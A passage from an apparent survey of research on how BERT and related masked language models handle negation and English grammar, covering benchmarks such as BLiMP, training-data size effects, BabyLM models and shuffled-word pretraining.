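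They also compared how the models ranked all the candidate words. The rankings for a fact and its negation were usually very similar. Replacing the subject, such as Einstein with Newton, generally changed the ranking more than adding "not" did. This is better evidence that "not" has a weak effect, because it doesn't depend on the top word alone.

One possible reason is that negated sentences are rarer in ordinary text. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences. For some subjects, the training text had only positive or only negated sentences, so the model had to infer "x is not bad" from "x is good", or the reverse. It scored 0.9 on sentences it had seen and 0.2 on those it had to infer. After fine-tuning to label sentences true or false, it scored 1.0. In this small language, then, adding negated sentences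 was not enough, but the model could learn the distinction from labels.

### What larger test sets changed

Eighteen nouns are few, and Ettinger warned against strong conclusions from such small sets. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, built two larger sets in the same style. They made 770 sentence pairs from templates and had GPT-3 write 750 more, which they checked by hand. They counted a model as sensitive to negation if its top prediction changed when they added "not":

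| Model | Original 18 pairs | 770 template pairs | 750 GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 17% | 54% | 36% |
| BERT, larger | 33% | 54% | 40% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 67% | 64% | 72% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 50% | 65% | 70% |

They suggest that the small set may have skewed earlier findings. This holds for how often BERT's prediction changes, but the new measure doesn't check whether the completed sentence is true. In Ettinger's examples, the larger BERT's top prediction changes from "bird" in "A robin is a ___" to "robin" in "A robin is not a ___". The measure counts this change as sensitivity, even though "A robin is not a robin" is false.

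Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated that the original set had a statistical power of only 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of detecting a real difference. But this figure applies to telling the two best models apart on *affirmative* sentences, so it doesn't undermine the finding that BERT failed on all 18 negated ones. If BERT chose at random, that would happen less than once in 260,000 tries. The bigger weakness of the original set is that all its sentences are of one unusual kind.

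### Giving the negation a reason

Ettinger also tried 16 sentence frames from a later experiment by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, half of them designed to sound natural. One of these is "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. The smaller BERT preferred the true ending in seven of the eight natural negated sentences, and the larger BERT in all eight. Neither model preferred the true ending in any of the eight less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___".

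Ettinger suspects that BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones in training. The larger BERT's top five predictions about quitting included both "easy" and "difficult", with or without the negation.

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that the problem is missing context. "Birds cannot fly" is a reasonable thing to say about some ostriches, or as a wrong answer in a quiz. If BERT completes the sentence with "fly", it may have failed to guess the situation rather than to process "not". They therefore put the relevant fact in the text itself:

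- Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___.

The context rules out "draw", regardless of what the model has learned about printers. To make the test hard, the verb was often the one the model considered most likely for that name and profession. In the affirmative contexts used for comparison, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible.

Their best model, a RoBERTa they had trained further on Wikipedia sentences with negations, repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated cases and 52% of the affirmative ones. They conclude that nearly all the models they tested are sensitive to negation and that the best one understands it. BERT did less well. Even after the same extra training, the larger BERT repeated the ruled-out verb almost 40% of the time when that verb was its top prediction. The rate fell to about 2% for verbs to which it gave a much lower probability,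 but such verbs are easy to avoid.

### Separating "not" from other words

The affirmative and negated contexts in that test differ in more than the negation. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the test and found that words of emphasis had a very large effect. After contexts such as "doesn't like to draw", the larger BERT repeated the ruled-out verb in 3% of cases when the next sentence began "She likes to", but in 96% when it began "She really does like to".

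They built a stricter test from pairs such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, they kept only cases in which it repeated the verb, so the starting rate was 100%. They then added one or two negations, or the harmless word "very", and measured how often the model stopped repeating the verb:

| Change | Should the verb disappear? | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
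|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | yes | 1% | 17% | 67% | 83% |
| "isn't happy to" | yes | 4% | 45% | 28% | 65% |
| Both negations | no | 2% | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| "very happy to" | no | 26% | 43% | 23% | 26% |

The smaller BERT fails completely, and "very" affects it more than "not" does. The larger BERT seems to react to "isn't", but about as much to "very", so its reaction may have nothing to do with negation. Only the larger RoBERTa comes close to the expected pattern, but it still repeats a ruled-out verb in 17% to 35% of cases and changes its answer too often when there are two negations.

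A further check replaced the pronoun with names. If Judith doesn't like to drink, that rules out "drink" in a second sentence about Judith, but not in one about Janet. A negation in the first sentence made the larger RoBERTa stop predicting the verb in 64% of cases when both sentences were about the same person, but in only 2% to 11% when they were about different people. The larger BERT didn't make this distinction.

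Some masked models use "not" to rule out a word when the context is suitable. The original conclusion about BERT mostly holds, but it doesn't apply to masked models in general.

### Training models to respond to "not"

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to correct the weakness in the smaller BERT. They gave it a Wikipedia sentence followed by its negation, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___", and trained it to make the original word unlikely:

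loss = −log(1 − P(soul | both sentences))

The loss is close to 0 when the probability of "soul" is low and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. The first sentence is essential because nothing else in the input shows that the negated sentence is false. In other examples, they repeated the sentence without a negation and trained the model to keep its old predictions, so that it wouldn't just learn to avoid repetition.

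They called the result BERTNOT and tested it on the LAMA facts. The table shows how often each model predicted the correct answer to the original fact, and how often it wrongly gave that answer in the negated version:

| Facts | BERT, original | BERT, negated | BERTNOT, original | BERTNOT, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 29.1% | 21.4% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Quiz questions | 13.5% | 8.6% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
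| Births and deaths | 10.2% | 3.8% | 10.3% | 1.1% |

Each model's error rate depends partly on how many answers it gets right without "not", so the two columns should be read together. BERT completed only 29.1% of the original Wikidata statements correctly, and its error rate on the negated ones was 21.4%, so it gave the known answer about three quarters as often with "not" as without. BERTNOT cut this ratio to about 40% and completed just as many of the original statements correctly. On the quiz questions, training BERT only to keep its old predictions lowered the error rate to 5.0%, so the new loss doesn't account for all of the improvement there.

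Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, changed the training task in another way. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences, added or removed a negation in half of the second sentences, and trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognize the altered pairs. If the first sentence is "The computer screen stayed blank", for example, removing the negation from "It didn't display any images" gives "It displayed some images", which no longer fits.

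This training reduced the smaller BERT's error rate on negated Wikidata facts from 22.3% to 2.4%. But Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach zero by predicting random words whenever a sentence contains a negation. Their other main test, CondaQA, is harder to pass this way. It asks each question about a passage and three edited versions: one rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. The smaller BERT answered correctly for all four versions only 3.4% of the time before the training and 3.6% after. The larger BERT improved from 3.6% to 11.1%, and the larger RoBERTa from 29.6% to 34.0%. It is evidently much easier to teach a model to avoid a forbidden word than to work out what a negated passage implies.

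Newer encoders, models that turn text into vectors for search and similar uses, also still don't capture negation properly, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), though training a BERT-based model on examples written by larger language models helped a lot. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compares 20 search models. Most of those that encode the query and the document separately do poorly on every type of negation, while nearly all of those that process the two together, including ones based on BERT, do well. A BERT network can therefore learn to use negation when its task requires it and the network can compare the two texts directly.

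### Allowing "any" without ruling out "bird"

A model may also process "not" internally and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found this in recent left-to-right models. Some components handled negation correctly, but late-layer attention promoted simple shortcuts, and switching it off greatly improved accuracy. Nothing similar is established for BERT, but the scope probes recovered the presence of "not" from the vectors of other words, so the information is at least available there.

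BERT clearly takes negation into account in some predictions, since adding a negation nearly always made "any" more probable in Bylinina and Tikhonov's test. But in the test by Kletz and colleagues, the smaller BERT hardly ever stopped predicting the verb that the negation ruled out. These results fit Kassner and Schütze's view that grammaticality and factual truth are mostly independent.

BERT's training probably explains much of the difference. In ordinary text, "not" makes "any" far more likely, so a model that connects the two words predicts missing words better. After "A robin is not a", the negation rules out "bird" but leaves thousands of other nouns, and "robin" is often still the best clue to the missing word. So BERT can learn that "not" permits "any" and still largely ignore "not" when it chooses a noun.

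## Scores across English grammar and how training changes them

The tests described so far use different sentences and scoring methods, so BERT's score on agreement in one study isn't directly comparable with its score on NPIs in another. BLiMP covers both, along with ten other areas of English grammar, and scores them all the same way. Salazar and colleagues tested the larger BERT on BLiMP, using PLL to score the sentences. In the table below, the figures for GPT-2 and individual people come from Warstadt and colleagues, and those for the smaller RoBERTa come from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020).

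| Area | Example | GPT-2 | RoBERTa, smaller | BERT, larger | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / *chairs. | 93.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| Ellipsis | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / *one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 86.6% | 91.4% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / *disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
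| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / *herself. | 99.6% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Control and raising | There was bound / *unable to be a fish escaping. | 80.5% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / *that many waiters find. | 81.3% | 90.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / *broken the unicycle. | 84.1% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| NPIs | The truck has clearly / *ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
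| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / *himself. | 80.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / *Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / *boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 83.5% | 80.7% | 90.0% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / *at most six guys. | 71.3% | 69.8% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| All 67 paradigms | | 81.5% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.6% |

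BERT scores within four points of individual people overall and about the same as them on subject-verb and reflexive agreement. The agreement score slightly overstates BERT's ability, because the subject is right next to the verb in four of the six paradigms. Quantifiers, argument structure and islands account for about two thirds of the points by which BERT falls short of people.

Argument structure depends largely on knowing individual verbs, for example that "disturb" takes an object and "boast" doesn't. The quantifier pairs depend on fine differences of meaning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the contrast between "more than" and "at least" after a negative word may involve pragmatic knowledge that is hard to learn from text.

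### Why BERT beats GPT-2 on islands

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't connect to from outside. In "Who does Amanda find while thinking about Lucille?", "who" is the object of "find". In "*Who does Amanda find Lucille while thinking about?", "who" would have to be the object of "about", but the clause that begins with "while" is an island. BERT correctly ranked the first sentence above the second, but GPT-2 ranked the second higher.

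GPT-2 probably goes wrong because it scores the words in order. After "Who does Amanda find", an object such as "Lucille" is more likely than "while". The mistake becomes clear only at the end of the sentence, where a low probability has to outweigh the bad sentence's higher score up to that point. BERT predicts each earlier word with the end of the sentence as context.

Salazar and colleagues report that RoBERTa scores around 10 points higher than GPT-2 on filler-gap sentences, islands and NPIs. They conclude that GPT-2 had trouble with them because it scores in one direction, not because of a limit on what a model can learn by predicting words. The table supports this for islands and filler-gap sentences, but the smaller RoBERTa gains only two points on NPIs, so most of the reported NPI gain must come from the larger version.

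RoBERTa also had four times as much training text as GPT-2 (160 GB against 40 GB), which could explain some of its lead. BERT is a better comparison because it had only 17 GB, and it still leads GPT-2 by 6.4 points on islands and 4.5 on NPIs. The exact size of the island gap is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues reprint a different GPT-2 score from BLiMP, 63.1%, presumably from an earlier version of its results.

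### Scores above people's

BERT's one-point lead over people on subject-verb agreement could easily be chance. Warstadt and colleagues collected about 100 human judgments for each paradigm, or 600 for subject-verb agreement, so the standard error of the human score is at least √(0.909 × 0.091 / 600) = 1.2 percentage points.

The lead of 5.4 points on determiner–noun agreement is too large for that explanation. But English speakers surely know that "that chairs" is wrong. The judges were online workers who earned 25 cents for every five judgments, and some of their errors were probably slips of attention, which a model doesn't make. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) suggests that the majority-vote figure of 96.4% may be a more accurate baseline, which would put BERT almost 12 points behind people.

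### How much text each area takes

Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa models that had learned from 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. For each amount of text they had three models, which were the best at predicting words out of 10 or 25 training runs. They also tested the standard smaller RoBERTa, which learned from about 30 billion words, including news and web pages. The first four columns below average the three models:

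| Area | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 60.6% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 53.2% | 77.5% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| NPIs | 55.3% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Argument structure | 60.2% | 70.5% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| Filler-gap | 61.4% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% | 90.1% |
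| Islands | 49.3% | 50.6% | 62.0% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| Quantifiers | 65.8% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| All 67 paradigms | 58.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 81.8% | 85.4% |

The first tenfold increase in training text adds 13 points overall, the second 6 and the third 3. Zhang and colleagues say nearly all the improvement on agreement comes between 1 million and 10 million words. That roughly holds for agreement between determiners and nouns, but subject-verb agreement gains another 14 points after 10 million words. They also point out that agreement is very common in text and usually involves words close together.

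They also say that filler-gap sentences and islands make 90% of their possible improvement by 100 million words, but in their own scores, filler-gap sentences have made about half of their total gain by then and islands only 40%. The largest gain on islands comes after 1 billion words, although the addition of news and web text may have helped as well as the larger amount of text. Quantifiers hardly improve at any stage.

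Scores vary between training runs, as they did for the LSTMs that Mueller and colleagues trained. The three models trained on 100 million words scored 78.1%, 86.9% and 87.5% on subject-verb agreement.

Probes for syntactic properties, such as parts of speech, reached 90% of their improvement with about 10 million words of pretraining text. But models may need much more text before they rely on such properties rather than on superficial cues. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels that fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and one superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". It then tested the model on sentences where the rules disagreed to see which one the model had learned. RoBERTa began to favour grammatical rules somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text.

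### Matching BERT with 100 million words

The learning curve also depends on how researchers train the model. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, trained an improved BERT design, LTG-BERT, on the British National Corpus. This is a balanced collection of about 100 million words of British English from the late twentieth century, and about a tenth of it is transcribed speech. They tried hiding single tokens, whole words, or spans of neighbouring tokens:

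| Model and text | What training hides | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Original smaller BERT, about 3 billion words | single tokens | 84.2% |
| LTG-BERT, 100 million words of Wikipedia and books | single tokens | 82.0% |
| LTG-BERT, British National Corpus | single tokens | 83.4% |
| LTG-BERT, British National Corpus | whole words | 80.1% |
| LTG-BERT, British National Corpus | spans | 84.2% |

With spans, the new model matched BERT on about a thirtieth of the text. Trained on Wikipedia and books, it scored 82.0%, while the RoBERTa models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 78.4% with the same amount of similar text. Better training may therefore replace much of the extra text that models seem to need. Samuel and colleagues found that one setting, the strength of a penalty on large parameter values, could change the score by 0.7 points. They suspect that poorly chosen settings held back earlier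 models trained on small corpora.

LTG-BERT used less text than the original BERT, but not less computation. It processed about as many tokens in training, so it went through its corpus roughly 1,000 times. A quarter of that training was enough to score 83.2% on BLiMP, so most of the repetition raised the score only slightly.

Hiding whole words during training lowered the score because PLL can leave the other pieces of a word visible, which doesn't happen in that training. BERT's second training task, recognizing whether one passage follows another, was unnecessary for grammar on this test, since adding it to LTG-BERT changed the score from 83.4% to 83.3%.

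### A sudden improvement during training

These studies tested finished models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead followed the smaller BERT design through training, using three random starting points. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts hidden words, fell sharply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, by which time the model had processed roughly 3 to 4 billion tokens.

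During this drop, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by using the heads' attention weights to guess which words depend on each other in newspaper sentences. The accuracy of these guesses jumped and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, still during the drop, the model's BLiMP score began to rise quickly.

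To find out whether the specialized heads cause the improvement, they added a term to the training loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ_i Σ_j γ(i, j)

The sums run over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes attention between them, and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between linked words | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP |
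|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty made the model worse at predicting words in general, which could have lowered its BLiMP score. But the model with the reward predicted words even worse and still scored 74%. This makes it more likely that losing the attention pattern lowered the score.

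The penalized model still scored well above 50% on BLiMP, so some of the benchmark must be learnable without the attention pattern, perhaps from word order and common combinations. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop is therefore too strong for BLiMP as a whole. Strengthening the pattern doesn't always help either, since rewarding it didn't raise the BLiMP score. Across ordinary training runs, the pattern's strength also didn't predict how capable the model was.

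### Combining masked and left-to-right training

Much of the recent work on small training sets comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Its main tracks limit the training text to 10 million or 100 million words, partly to make models more useful for studying how children learn grammar. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT won both of that year's text tracks.

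*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) describes how GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. A left-to-right model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, whereas BERT uses the vector at a blank to predict the hidden token. GPT-BERT predicts the hidden token from the vector just before the blank, so both tasks make their predictions from the same position and can share all the network's parameters. The tasks differ only in whether the input contains blanks and whether the network can use words to the right.

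The submitted models had one part left-to-right training to fifteen parts masked training. They are compared here with LTG-BERT and with the organizers' two baselines:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right baseline | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| Masked baseline | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| LTG-BERT | 80.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-BERT | 81.2% | 86.1% |

GPT-BERT scores higher than the original BERT after training on about 3% as much text. It beats LTG-BERT by less than a point, and the studies filtered the BLiMP pairs slightly differently, so the table gives little evidence that combining the tasks helps with grammar. The masked baseline has essentially the same design as LTG-BERT but scores 16 to 20 points lower, which Charpentier and Samuel think may be mostly due to a smaller training budget.

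These results only partly support the conclusion of Bazin and colleagues' review that masked models do better than left-to-right models on syntactic tests. The best masked models do, but the masked baseline scores lower than the left-to-right baseline with either amount of text.

GPT-BERT also provides a closer test of the benefit of two-sided context, because researchers can score the same network with either the whole sentence or only the words to the left. Charpentier and Samuel trained versions with different mixtures of masked and left-to-right training. BLiMP scores were generally higher when the network could use the whole sentence, and the best mixture for this was one part left-to-right training to seven parts masked. When networks could use only the words to the left, those with more equal mixtures scored highest, but still below the best two-sided results.

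In the final comparison, the kind of text made a larger difference than the mixture of tasks. The smaller GPT-BERT was trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and machine-written texts from Cosmopedia. Training on Cosmopedia alone lowered its BLiMP score by 7.1 points, while training on either of the other sources alone lowered it by less than half a point.

The winners of the 2025 BabyLM challenge scored 71% on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words and 77% when trained on 100 million, lower than GPT-BERT had scored. This may be because, from 2025, the organizers limited models to ten passes through the text, whereas the larger GPT-BERT had made more than 200. Bazin and colleagues object to repeated passes because a child hears each sentence only once. They also find that no model in their review trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human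 level on syntactic tests.

The hybrid's results in other languages are mixed. In Romanian, GPT-BERT consistently did better than GPT-2 when both were trained on the same text, scoring 70% to 77% on the hand-written pairs of *BLiMP-RO*, while GPT-2 scored 65% to 73%. Both models used only the words to the left in this comparison, so the lead must come from GPT-BERT's training or design. Each tenfold increase in video captions added about 9 points to both models' scores. More text helped even when the number of training updates was the same, so the gain didn't come merely from longer training.

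In Chinese, by contrast, the winning team of a 2026 competition found that adding left-to-right training lowered its scores. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that models using only two-sided context made up 13 of the 18 ranked entries. The team thinks its scores fell because the competition scored every model with context on both sides, so practice at left-to-right prediction did not help.

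### Training on shuffled sentences

A model might get good results without learning grammar, just by learning which words tend to appear in the same sentence. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this by training the smaller RoBERTa design on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" might become "cabinet table the are to on keys the the". Other versions kept some groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together.

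They then fine-tuned each model on normal sentences. The table shows three tasks: MNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another; PAWS, on whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning; and CoLA, on whether a sentence is acceptable. The first two scores are accuracies, and the CoLA score is a Matthews correlation:

| Training before fine-tuning | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
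| Normal text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 0.52 |
| Shuffled, groups of four kept | 83.8% | 94.3% | 0.35 |
| Fully shuffled | 82.6% | 89.7% | 0.31 |
| Random words with normal frequencies | 71.9% | 58.6% | 0.01 |
| Normal text, no position information | 63.4% | 57.2% | 0.02 |

The fully shuffled model lost only 3.3 points on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. Even on PAWS, which depends on word order, it came within five points of the normal model. It could learn word order during fine-tuning, when sentences were in their normal order, but the model without position information could not. Shuffling seems to lower scores more on CoLA, the only one of these tasks that directly tests acceptability, but CoLA scores varied too much between runs for a firm comparison.

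Probes, which are trained classifiers, sometimes recovered syntactic properties from the shuffled models almost as well as from the normal one. The shuffled models did perform worse when Sinha and colleagues tested syntax without further training, using the models' own word predictions as Goldberg's agreement tests do.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that information about which words occur together largely explains the success of masked language models on applied tasks. This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuned scores and probes as evidence of grammar learned in pretraining. It challenges BERT's results on minimal pairs much less, because those use the pretrained model's predictions without fine-tuning.

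The study also doesn't show that normally trained models ignore word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, which were trained on unscrambled text, on scrambled sentences. In English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian, full scrambling reduced the models' accuracy at restoring hidden content words almost to zero, and the right word was rarely among their top five predictions. Accuracy fell less, but still a great deal, when only the content words changed places or when a word swapped places with one that depended on it.

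These models use word order when they predict words. But scrambled sentences are very unlike their training text, so the drop can't be due entirely to lost grammatical information. The milder changes are more informative because they leave more of the sentence intact.

The same study replaced words with their dictionary forms, which removes endings that mark number, tense or case. This had little effect in Chinese, which has few such endings, but substantially lowered accuracy in German, Spanish and Russian. The models therefore appear to use inflection as well as word order in highly inflected languages.
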